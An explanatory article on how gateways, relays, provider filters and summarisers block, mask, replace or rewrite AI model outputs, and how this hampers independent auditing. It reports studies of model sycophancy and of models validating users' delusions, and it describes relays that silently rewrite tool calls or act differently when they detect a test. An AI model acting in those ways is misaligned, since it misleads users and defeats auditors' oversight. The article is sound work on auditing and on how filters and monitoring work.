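# Intermediaries that filter or rewrite AI model outputs, and what they do to independent auditing

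## How an answer travels from the model to the user

Most people and companies use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, through programs that send requests over the internet to a model on someone else's computers. Requests and answers usually pass through other systems on the way. These may check requests for dangerous content, choose which model will answer, shorten the model's written reasoning, or handle accounts and payment. An intermediary is any system on this path that can read or change requests or answers, whoever runs it. A safety filter inside the AI company's own data centre counts as one, and so does a reseller in another country. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures published by OpenRouter, a large reseller, which reports over 500 models, more than 10 million users and over 300 trillion tokens a month (a token is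 a word or part of a word).

Intermediaries that filter or rewrite a model's answers complicate independent auditing, in which a party that neither built nor sells a system tests its behaviour. An outside auditor typically sends requests and studies the answers. Those answers may differ from what the model generated, and they may show no sign of the change.

### The request on its way to the model

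For example, a farm insurer's claims program might use a language model to answer a farmer whose cattle died after a pesticide spill. The program asks the model to draft a reply and file it in the claims system through a tool call, which is a structured instruction that the model writes and the user's software carries out. The request contains the farmer's letter, the name of the model, a list of tools the model may call, and a system prompt with the insurer's standing instructions. Many requests take a shorter route than the one described here, skipping the gateway, the relay, or both.

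The request first reaches the insurer's gateway. A gateway forwards requests to one or more model providers, and the user's own organisation or a contracted supplier often runs it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how one works for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Each employee signs in to the gateway with a personal credential. The gateway applies the organisation's access and budget rules, then forwards the request under a single credential belonging to the organisation. Companies can use Anthropic's gateway software or third-party software, which Anthropic does not audit.

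A gateway can read the whole request, and many gateways change it on purpose. WSO2's *Guardrails overview* covers policies that validate, filter or transform content in both directions. An add-on for LiteLLM, another gateway, replaces personal data with placeholders before the request reaches the model and restores the real values in the reply. The claims clerk would read a letter addressed to the farmer by name, although the model never wrote that name.

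Gateways also change requests by accident. Claude Code places a short block at the start of the system prompt to identify the client program, and Anthropic's servers remove that block before the model reads the prompt. According to Anthropic, the removal works only if the block arrives unchanged and in first position. If a gateway puts another instruction ahead of the block, the block reaches the model. If a gateway merges the block with the instructions after it, the servers treat the merged text as identification and delete all of it, including the organisation's own instructions. An employee using the model would see only that it was not following those instructions.

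The request goes from the gateway to a relay, a third-party service that resells or forwards access to other companies' models. Several authors call it a router. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that customers choose relays for lower prices, convenient payment or access to models that are unavailable in their region. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the relay picks an account from a pool that it holds with the providers, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, passes the answer back and records the usage for billing.

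A relay may also choose the model. Yao and colleagues describe a common method in which the relay compares the request with a stored collection of reference questions, each linked to a model, and picks from the models linked to the closest matches. It may then add hidden system messages, tool descriptions or retrieved passages. The relay's operator treats both the collection and the added text as private assets. Customers can inspect the answers and their account records, but usually cannot see what the relay sends to the model.

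The provider, the company that runs the model, then applies an input filter. A filter is a program that inspects a request or an answer and may block, mask, replace or reroute it. Anthropic runs automated checks on every user request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, covering everything the model reads, not only the latest message. Text inserted by a gateway or relay can therefore set off the filter, even if the user's own words would have passed. When a filter declines a request, the customer gets an ordinary response with a refusal code and usually the name of the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic warns there that beneficial life sciences work can trigger the biology category, so a letter about poisoned cattle might plausibly do so too.

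### The answer on its way back

The model reads what is left of the request and usually writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before an answer. Then it writes the letter and the tool call.

The provider's output filter checks the model's answer as the model produces it. Providers often stream an answer, sending it in pieces while the model is still writing, and the filter can stop it partway through. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers this case, in which the stream ends with a refusal code. OpenAI sometimes holds a stream back while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the customer receives none of it. After blocking an answer, the provider may send the request to a second model, whose answer is called a fallback.

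Filters can also mask personal data. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a filter that detects such data in requests and answers. It either blocks the content and sends a message the customer wrote in advance, or replaces the data with a label such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information), the filter checks text but ignores the contents of tool calls. In the insurer's case, it could remove the farmer's email address from the letter but leave it in the instruction that files the letter. If the customer has turned logging on, the request log keeps the original wording, including names the filter masked before the model saw them, so an auditor can't treat that log as a record of what the model read.

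The reasoning trace takes a separate path, through a summariser. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI also shows users only summaries of the reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Because the provider runs the summariser, only the provider has both versions in readable form.

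The letter, the tool call and the summary then pass back through the relay and the gateway, which have the same powers over the answer as they had over the request. Tool calls are the most sensitive. As Xie and colleagues point out, a relay can rewrite a tool call while keeping its format valid, and the user's software never receives the original. A coding assistant runs commands on the machine of the developer using it, so one altered command is enough for an attacker to run code there.

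### Why encryption does not prevent changes

Each connection on this route normally uses transport layer security (TLS), which encrypts messages between two endpoints and lets the receiver detect any tampering on the way. The insurer's program has a TLS connection to the gateway, the gateway has another to the relay, and the relay has a third to the provider, so no connection runs directly from the program to the provider. An intermediary that checks, routes or edits messages has to decrypt each one first, and it encrypts the message again before passing it on. Between those two steps, the full text is unencrypted in the intermediary's memory.

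The relay can rewrite an answer even when all three connections are working correctly. TLS assures the gateway that nobody altered the message after it left the relay, but not that the relay itself left it unchanged. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), a standards document for HTTP, the web's message protocol, notes that TLS guarantees integrity only over a single connection, and a path may consist of several. Its remedy is a digital signature, a code that lets anyone check who issued a message and that it has not changed since. The signature can span the whole path.

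Anthropic has a check that catches some rewriting of requests on their way to the model. Its models return their reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's program sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the servers now return an error if the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages differ from those that produced the block. This applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and it helps auditors only a little. It would miss a relay that inserts the same hidden instruction at every turn, because nothing changes between turns, and it does not cover the answer on its way back to the user.

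### Notation for the path

To show where a change happened, let *q* be the request that the user's program sends and *q′* the request that the model reads after every intermediary has made its additions and deletions. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) calls *q′* the effective request and notes that it can differ from *q* for routine reasons, such as a service filling in default settings.

The raw output *y* is the text or tool call that the model itself generated, before anything else touched it. If *M* is the model, then *y* = *M*(*q′*). The delivered output *z* is what the user or the user's software actually received. Between them stands *T*, which represents all the changes on the way back:

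*z* = *T*(*y*)

In the insurer's case *T* has three parts, and the provider's comes first: *z* = *T*<sub>gateway</sub>(*T*<sub>relay</sub>(*T*<sub>provider</sub>(*y*))). If nobody changes anything, *z* = *y*.

An unexpected answer can come from *q′*, *M* or *T*. Suppose the insurer's gateway adds an instruction never to admit liability, and the farmer gets an evasive letter. No intermediary changed the answer, so *z* equals *y*, but the model would have written a different letter in reply to *q*. In model substitution, a relay serves a cheaper model under the advertised name, which changes *M* and can leave everything else the same.

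*T* may also vary from one request to the next. Wu and colleagues assume in their analysis that a relay may behave differently depending on the account, the prompt or whether it recognises a test. Xie and colleagues describe a relay that alters tool calls only after a specific keyword or number of requests. A finite set of test requests can miss such changes entirely.

### Five kinds of change

The changes that make up *T* fall into five kinds, with an example of each from the insurer's letter.

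| Change | What the intermediary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops the answer and sends a notice or nothing | The clerk gets a refusal because a filter mistook the pesticide details for a request to cause harm |
| Masking | Covers parts of the answer and leaves the rest | "Dear Mr Harris" arrives as "Dear {NAME}" |
| Replacing | Sends another model's answer | A less capable model writes the letter after a filter stops the first |
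| Summarising | Sends a shorter version by another model | Two pages of reasoning about policy exclusions arrive as four sentences |
| Rewriting | Alters or adds wording | A relay changes the claim number in the tool call |

A change of any kind may be a visible intervention, which is marked in the response, or a silent intervention, which is not. Replacement fits the notation a little awkwardly, because *T* discards *y* and substitutes a different model's text. With Anthropic's fallback, for example, the response includes the name of the model that answered. When a customer has not asked for streaming, the response omits whatever the first model had written before the filter stopped it. The usage record still includes those tokens, so the customer can learn that the text existed and roughly how long it was, but cannot read it.

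Many of the changes intermediaries make are part of ordinary service. A gateway may convert an answer from one provider's format to another's, a relay may return a stored answer to a repeated question, and a customer may have agreed to fallbacks in advance. HTTP itself permits intermediaries to transform messages and sometimes requires it, for instance when they convert between protocol versions. Backman and colleagues think it impractical to strictly separate safe changes from unsafe ones in general, since applications disagree about which parts of a message matter. For an auditor, the distinction depends largely on what the user was told and accepted. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a relay doesn't necessarily breach its terms by differing from the official service, because the purchased service may include disclosed additions.

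### What an audit may ask

An independent auditor of such a path may ask what the model generated, what the user received, and which party changed it along the way. The answers serve different purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a model tends to give dangerous advice needs *y*, because an effective filter can hide that tendency. A consumer body that tests what the insurer's customers read needs *z*, and may not care how the letter was produced. A court or regulator that has to assign responsibility needs to know who turned *y* into *z*.

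Even when both texts are available and differ, the difference does not show who is responsible. Wu and colleagues observe that when several intermediaries handle a request, the final response may reveal a problem without showing which of them caused it. The insurer could compare records. If the wrong claim number was already in the tool call when it reached the gateway, the gateway did not cause the error. To trace the error further back, the insurer needs the relay's records, which the relay wrote itself.

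## What an audit can infer, and from which interface

An outside auditor usually sees only the delivered output *z* and measures the share of answers that break a rule, for instance by explaining how to make a poison. That rate describes the whole path from the model to the auditor, including every filter. The auditor must infer the model's own behavior from that rate, and very different models can produce the same one.

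### Two models with the same delivered rate

Suppose an auditor sends the same 1,000 prompts to two systems, each made up of a model and an output filter. Model A writes a prohibited answer to 8% of the prompts, and its filter stops 90% of those answers. Model B writes a prohibited answer to 1% of them, and its filter stops 20%.

| Out of 1,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited answers the model writes | 80 | 10 |
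| Prohibited answers the filter stops | 72 | 2 |
| Prohibited answers the user receives | 8 | 8 |
| Delivered rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The auditor finds eight prohibited answers from each system and gives both the same score. With the filters off, 8% of one system's answers would be prohibited, compared with 1% of the other's.

In general, let *r* be the raw rate, the share of prompts to which the model writes a prohibited answer. Let *s* be the share of those answers that the filter stops, and *d* the delivered rate. Then

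*d* = *r*(1 − *s*)

The auditor can measure *d*, but not *r* or *s*. A delivered rate of 0.8% could come from a model with a raw rate of 0.8% and no filter, or from a model that breaks the rule every time behind a filter that stops 99.2% of its answers. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Testing more prompts would make the estimate of *d* more precise but leave *r* as uncertain as before. If the filter only removes answers, the auditor can conclude that *r* is no lower than *d*.

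The difference between the two models would show if their filters weakened. If an attacker found a phrasing that halved the share of prohibited answers each filter stops, A would deliver them in response to 4.4% of prompts and B to 0.9%.

### What marked blocks add

Where a system marks its blocks, as Anthropic does with refusal codes, the auditor can count them too. Let *b* be the share of prompts that end in a marked block. For every prohibited answer the model wrote, either the filter blocked it or the user received it. The raw rate therefore cannot exceed the delivered rate plus the blocked share:

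*d* ≤ *r* ≤ *d* + *b*

The upper limit is loose because filters also stop harmless answers. Suppose A's filter stopped 28 harmless answers and the 72 prohibited ones, and B's stopped 3 harmless answers and the 2 prohibited ones. Then *b* is 10% for A and 0.5% for B. The auditor can say that A's raw rate lies between 0.8% and 10.8%, and B's between 0.8% and 1.3%.

The auditor now knows that B's raw rate is low, but learns much less about A, because all 100 blocks might have been false alarms. The auditor cannot show that A is the worse model, since a raw rate of 0.8% remains possible for both. The more harmless answers a filter blocks, the less an auditor can learn about the model from the blocks.

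To replace the range with a single figure, the auditor needs *p*, the share of blocks that were justified. The raw rate is then *d* + *p* × *b*. For A, *p* is 72%, so the raw rate is 0.8% + 7.2% = 8%. An auditor could estimate *p* by reading a random sample of the blocked answers, but usually only the provider has them.

The upper limit also depends on the system marking every block. If A's filter replaced each blocked answer with a bland paragraph and didn't mark the change, the auditor would count no blocks and conclude that the raw rate was exactly 0.8%, a tenth of the true rate. When the system falls back to a second model, the auditor should count the second model's answer as a block of the first model's. Otherwise a prohibited answer from the second model would count against the first, and the lower limit could exceed the first model's true rate. The limits also hold for requests that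 an input filter stops, if *r* means the rate at which the model would have written prohibited answers.

### Whether testing delivered answers is enough

One could reply that the raw rate does not matter. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's text harms someone only when it reaches a person, or software that acts on it.
2. What reaches them is the delivered output.
3. An auditor who uses the product as a customer would receives delivered outputs from the same system.
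4. So the auditor's rate estimates the rate that users meet, and the raw output adds nothing.

The first step is reasonable for a chatbot or a claims program, and the second is true by definition. The third is the most difficult because it requires the system to be the same over time and across interfaces, which are the routes by which people reach it, such as a consumer chatbot or a developer API.

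A provider can change a filter without releasing a new model or changing the model's name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) addresses this problem with a public website that charts how often automated moderation flags Wikipedia pages on social topics over time.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scores how strongly systems endorse a pseudo-scientific claim, gives an example of how far a product can drift from the model it is named after. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through its API and 71.7 on its website. In another round of tests, the API score was a steady 75, while the website averaged 5.5, with many zeros. A new filter, new instructions or a different model on the website could have caused the difference. An audit of the website in one round would have been badly wrong about the other.

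Defenders of delivered testing can answer that auditors should test more often. This costs more and works only for the periods the auditor covers. Frequent testing matters more for a product like A, whose low rate depends almost entirely on its filter.

Another objection is that people reach the same model through other interfaces, which may have weaker filters or none. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, through both the website and the API. The statements concerned religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and subjects such as violence and drugs. GPT-4o, used as the judge, classified 18% of each website's answers as moderated, compared with 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's.

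The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. A separate classifier, judging each answer on its own, labelled 82% of website answers and 58% of API answers as moderated. The human annotators and another judge, Claude Haiku, agreed on only 14% of the moderation comparisons for ChatGPT. Still, an audit of the website would probably understate how much unmoderated output developers and their customers receive. The farm insurer in the earlier example reaches its model through an API, so an auditor would learn little about its letters by testing the public chatbot.

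The last objection is that a regulator with only the delivered rate would not know which company to approach. Models A and B have the same delivered rate, but A needs retraining and B needs a better filter. If the insurer's gateway supplies A's filter, the delivered rate depends on both the model and the gateway. The insurer's rate could then rise tenfold if it switched to a gateway without a filter, even though the model had not changed.

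None of this refutes the argument as it applies to a consumer body that wants to know what customers read, but the conclusion must be limited to users of one interface, over one period, with prompts like the auditor's.

### Whether only the raw output matters

The opposite argument is that an auditor should test the model with everything else switched off, because attackers can get around filters, developers can forget to switch them on, and one model may serve hundreds of products, each with its own filters. Testing this way would immediately show the difference between 8% and 1%. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to predict what happens when the protections fail.

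A raw test can mislead people about present danger, though. Suppose model C has a raw rate of 2% and no filter. C looks much safer than A in a raw test, yet its users receive prohibited answers two and a half times as often as A's users. A raw test also misses the filter's mistakes and any relay that rewrites tool calls. In the example, A's filter blocked 28 harmless answers in 1,000, and someone with a legitimate question about pesticides would see such a block as a refusal.

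A more basic difficulty is that a model has no single raw rate. The rate changes with the effective request *q′*, which may include hidden instructions, earlier messages and search results. A test with an empty system prompt measures a situation that few chatbot users are in. To choose a realistic *q′*, the auditor needs the detailed knowledge of the product that the raw test was meant to make unnecessary.

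An auditor who has both *r* and *d* from the same prompts can calculate the filter's contribution, *s* = 1 − *d*/*r*. This is 90% for A and 20% for B, so the regulator can see which part to repair.

### Comparing the developer API with the chatbot

Researchers rarely have access to a model with its filters off, so many test it through the developer API. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The review found that 96% of the studies worked mainly through APIs. Neither the API nor the chatbot gives the model's raw output, but comparing them can still show whether a result from one interface holds for the other.

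In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. From March to May 2026, they sent each question to the API and the chatbot seconds apart, and repeated the whole test five times in fresh browser sessions. They turned off memory everywhere and web search where they could.

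On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Its answers were also more consistent across runs, agreeing 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8%. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, close to the 4.5-point difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API.

The gap between the two interfaces varied by benchmark. On school-level science questions their scores were almost equal, at 99.0% and 98.6%. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test that describes a personal dispute from each side in turn. A model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of disputes through the API and 56% in the chatbot. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chatbot. Two of the 42 statistically significant differences favoured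 the chatbot, both with GPT-5.3 Instant. As a result, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant on a social bias benchmark through the API but lost to it in the chatbot.

Short questions with set answers are easy to score but unlike many real conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user whose opening messages involved conspiracy theories, signs of mania or loose scientific speculation. The researchers used 14 of these openings with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through the API and in ChatGPT. Two research assistants marked good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true, and rated each instance from 1 to 3.

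GPT-4o looked far worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its bad behaviours added up to 12.7 points per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 looked somewhat better through the API, with 1.95 points for bad behaviour against 2.26 in ChatGPT, and 5.05 for good behaviour against 3.22. With 14 conversations in each setting, the GPT-5 differences are too small to be sure of, but the GPT-4o result is harder to dismiss.

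Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 API results from October 2025 with those from August on the same prompts. In August, bad behaviours outweighed good ones about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI says this API endpoint points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model may have changed while its name stayed the same.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared health advice from ChatGPT and the API. They took 50 patients' questions from an online medical service and asked each one three times per setting. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer than the API's (377 words against 268) and easier to read, and they asked the user for more information more often (76% of the time against 54%). With GPT-5.4, the pattern largely reversed. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the API's and asked for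 more information less often (52% of the time against 77%).

The medical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, the researchers measured the overlap between two answers in the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals they mentioned. It was 0.62 between an API answer and a ChatGPT answer, and 0.65 between two answers from the same interface. The levels of care that answers named, such as self-care or an emergency department, did not differ significantly. An API test of these models might therefore be a fair guide to which conditions ChatGPT raises, but it might not reliably show whether patients would understand its answers or be asked a follow-up question.

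Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT's health feature, ChatGPT Health. It activated for only 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight all concerned someone else's health. An auditor who had selected the feature by hand might not have noticed that ordinary ChatGPT was answering those eight.

Studies of the same product can disagree. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT with two-sided disputes and found GPT-5.3 to be 24 points more sycophantic in the chatbot than through the API. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of dispute and found GPT-5.3 Instant 3 points less sycophantic in the chatbot, a difference that could be chance. Klem and Peters used 1,000 pairs of stories and Wang and colleagues used 100, which may explain some of the disagreement, but hardly all of it.

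Results on the social bias benchmark also conflicted. Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts and found GPT-5.3 Instant 2.5 points more accurate in ChatGPT than through the API. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, used ChatGPT without logging in and found it 2.8 points less accurate than the API, a borderline result. The account type or the date may explain the difference, or OpenAI may have changed something without changing the model's name. An audit report that identifies the system only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-5.3" therefore omits details that can reverse its findings.

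### Which causes the comparisons can separate

Likely causes of these gaps are hidden system prompts, memory of earlier conversations, filters, and routing, which sends some requests to a different model. The three main studies could separate very few of these causes.

| Possible cause | Wang and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Tested in part, with published copies of the chatbots' prompts | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
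| Memory | Off | Off between conversations | Off |
| Filters | Cannot separate | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
| Routing | Tested in part, by rotating accounts | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |

Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to their API requests. This made the API almost as inconsistent from run to run as the chatbots. The average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five systems with available prompts, counting gaps in either direction. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so system prompts could still explain the gap, though the test makes that less likely. Wang and colleagues also varied the settings for randomness and for how long the model reasons. Changing the randomness had no significant effect, and changing the reasoning setting mattered in only one of eight tests.

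Memory cannot have caused the gaps in the three studies, because all three kept it off. Ordinary users often have it on, so the chatbots they use may differ from the API more than the studies found.

Filters are harder to judge because no researcher could switch them off, but the direction of a gap gives some evidence. A filter that only blocks answers can reduce the number of bad answers a user receives, but cannot increase it. Stricter blocking in the chatbot might help explain why GPT-4o behaved better there. It cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as sycophantic in its chatbot, and a blocking filter on the API seems unlikely to have targeted mild flattery. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports another gap in this direction, with seven models scoring as more hostile on psychological questionnaires in the chatbot than through the API.

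Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to sound warm may make chatbots more sycophantic, but they say their design can't confirm this. DeepSeek's model was a large exception in their results, siding with both parties to a dispute in 82% of cases through the API and 43% in the chatbot.

Routing could account for part of the GPT-4o result. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI had said it might send sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and they found no indication that this happens on the API. They reached the API through OpenRouter, so their API answers also passed through a relay. Wang and colleagues rotated trials across several accounts and found no significant effect, but they would have missed hidden experiments on groups of users.

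Web search is the only product feature that a study has tested both on and off. Encarnación and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the API 401 questions about bias and safety, three times in each condition. Without search, ChatGPT was less accurate than the API on the safety questions, at 85.9% against 88.5%. With search, it was more accurate, at 84.4% against 80.6%. An auditor who did not record the search setting could therefore report either interface as the more accurate one. The two interfaces also had only about 4% of their cited web addresses in common.

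### A disputed election test

The choice of interface became a public dispute shortly before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published on November 2, described an ongoing study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that funds research on democracy. The study asked seven chatbots and search assistants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

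The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that its separate internal study of Claude had produced comparable results through the API and the web interface.

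Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The company says its deployed models have additional monitoring and its own system prompt to reduce election-related abuse, and API requests normally have no such prompt unless the developer writes one. However, Aciman said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive. If the safeguards correct voting information, the web version should make fewer mistakes. The nonprofit's comparison tested this and counts against Anthropic's explanation, though outsiders can't check how close the "comparable" results were. Other benchmarks can't settle the matter because the gap varies so much with the model and the question. The most convincing test would be to ask both interfaces the same voting questions on the same day and publish all the answers.

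AI companies have responded to audits by distinguishing the interface tested from the product the public uses. In 2024, reporters at the news site Proof News tested election answers through developer interfaces. The site's *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports Meta's objection that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would use a different product. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford told the site that the company's election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later, according to *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

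The reply may explain why an API test overstates a chatbot's errors, but the API's errors can still do harm. Developers build products on these APIs, so a voter using a local news site's election assistant could receive the API's answer, including the wrong deadline.

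## Filters that block, replace or reroute an answer

Anthropic and the nonprofit that tested election answers disagreed about whether Claude's safeguards had been active. A record of what each filter did to each answer would have settled the disagreement. Some systems keep such records and give customers part of them, while others change answers without leaving any trace.

### Before, during and after generation

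Most filters are classifiers, small AI systems trained to recognise one kind of content. A classifier gives a text a score, such as a probability of harm, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules about what its biology classifier should allow and stop, then trains the classifier on examples based on those rules.

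If an input filter blocks a request before the model answers, there is usually no raw output for anyone to examine.

A provider that streams an answer can show text before the filter has finished checking it and withdraw that text later. An auditor who saves only the finished page will miss the withdrawn text.

An output filter that waits for the complete answer can judge it as a whole. But Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that it may act too late for a tool call, because the user's software may already have carried out the instruction. For example, a filter that reads the insurer's finished letter cannot undo a claim that the software has already filed.

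### Blocks and refusals

A model can also decline a request because it was trained to. That refusal is the raw output, so *z* equals *y* if nothing changes it. When a filter blocks an answer, the user receives a notice that the model didn't write. The two can look almost the same on screen, but a model's own refusals carry over to every product built on it, while a block disappears when someone switches the filter off.

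Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to tell the two apart from outside. They used a collection of answers in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, which they sorted into three types:

- An error refusal is an error message from the API in place of an answer.
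- A canned refusal is a fixed text that comes back word for word in reply to different questions.
- A generated refusal is any other answer that a second language model, given the person's Wikipedia summary for comparison, labelled as a refusal.

Noels and colleagues treat errors and canned texts as signs of a filter outside the model, and generated refusals as a result of training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT sent canned texts, and the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan occasionally did too. Every model generated some refusals.

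Gemini returned far more errors with its default safety filters on than with most of them off. The two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for all of the difference.

Sorting refusals by repetition can also mistake a filter that varies its notices for a model, or a model that often repeats a phrase for a filter. The second language model made mistakes too. For example, it classified a Gemini answer as a refusal when the answer began by explaining that there were two famous men called Michael Collins.

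A product's web page can provide more direct evidence. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, examined the code of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and inferred that Microsoft had added a separate blocking layer for election questions in May 2024, a month before the European Parliament elections. When they asked about elections that July, Copilot said it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested Bing search results. They also describe repeating a prompt with one phrase changed at a time, such as "EU election" to "US election", to see which words trigger a block. Across ten languages and three chatbots, they found major inconsistencies in moderation. The findings are from 2024, and a redesigned page could remove the clues they found in the code.

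### How placement and rewriting change what an auditor sees

Hu and colleagues had something that outside auditors lack, the model's unfiltered answer to every prompt. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. The researchers sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the filters off, and people labelled the answers. They then worked out what users would have received with Microsoft's moderation filter in different positions. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

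| Set-up | Harmful answers shown | Requests blocked | Useful answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46 | 0 | 1,175 |
| Input filter | 16 | 622 | 598 |
| Output filter | 30 | 120 | 1,071 |
| Both filters | 12 | 651 | 573 |
| Output filter with rewriting | 30 | 3 | 1,188 |

The input filter blocked 622 of the 1,250 requests, although the models would have given harmful answers to only 46. Of the blocked requests, 592 would have received a harmless answer. The output filter was more selective, but it still blocked 104 harmless answers along with 16 harmful ones. The number of blocks therefore depended much more on the filter and its position than on how the models behaved.

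Many of the blocks in ordinary use also seem to be false alarms. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real requests from two days of traffic. With both filters on, the system blocked about 0.15% of them, and an automatic grader judged the user's prompt safe in roughly four-fifths of those cases. Privacy rules prevented anyone from checking the grader's judgments by hand.

The last row of the table shows the results when the system rewrote flagged answers instead of blocking them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tried to write a safe version, and the same filter checked it once. If the filter flagged the new version, the system blocked it. Rewriting replaced 117 of the 120 blocked answers, and the annotators judged all 117 replacements safe and relevant. For users, this is clearly better than a notice that the answer was blocked.

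Rewrites are worse for an auditor if the product doesn't mark them. The auditor would see 30 harmful answers and three blocks and, using the bounds for marked blocks, put the raw rate between 2.4% and 2.6%. The true rate was 3.7%. Ordinary blocking would have given a much wider range, from 2.4% to 12%, but that range would have included the true rate.

Rewriting can also remove things the auditor is looking for. Hu and colleagues read 109 rewritten answers. In 37, the smaller model had kept the substance but cut the average length from 382 words to 248. It had turned the other 72 into refusals that averaged 61 words. Rewriting had removed crisis hotline details from some answers on topics close to self-harm, though the researchers couldn't estimate how often this happens. An auditor checking whether the main model offers hotline numbers would blame that model for the omission.

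### What a log of every stage can attribute

Logging the outcome at each stage makes it possible to tell which part of a system stopped an answer. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, sits behind a filter called Jev, which estimates the probability that a text is harmful. Jev blocked any prompt that scored 0.9 or more and passed any that scored below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model answered and Jev checked the answer too, unless it was a refusal.

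The researchers used 720 harmful requests from the AdvBench and XSTest collections, and 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

| Prompts | Input blocked | Model refused | Output blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, AdvBench | 510 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful, XSTest | 151 | 7 | 5 | 37 |
| Harmless, XSTest | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

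Without the log, an auditor would know only that ten harmless questions went unanswered. The log shows that the output check was responsible for six of those, the model for three and the input filter for one, so a developer who wanted fewer false alarms should start with the output check. That check read each answer without the question, which may be why it blocked harmless answers about violence in sport and fiction.

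The log records which part acted first, but another part might have stopped the same request. The model refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts without the input filter but only 12 with it, because the filter blocked the other 181 first. Someone who took the log's 12 refusals as a measure of the model's caution would underestimate that caution sixteenfold and credit the filter with 181 blocks that made no difference to the user. Cognetti and Krishnamachari could correct for this because they had stored an unfiltered answer to every prompt. An outside evaluator would need a version of the system without filters to do the same.

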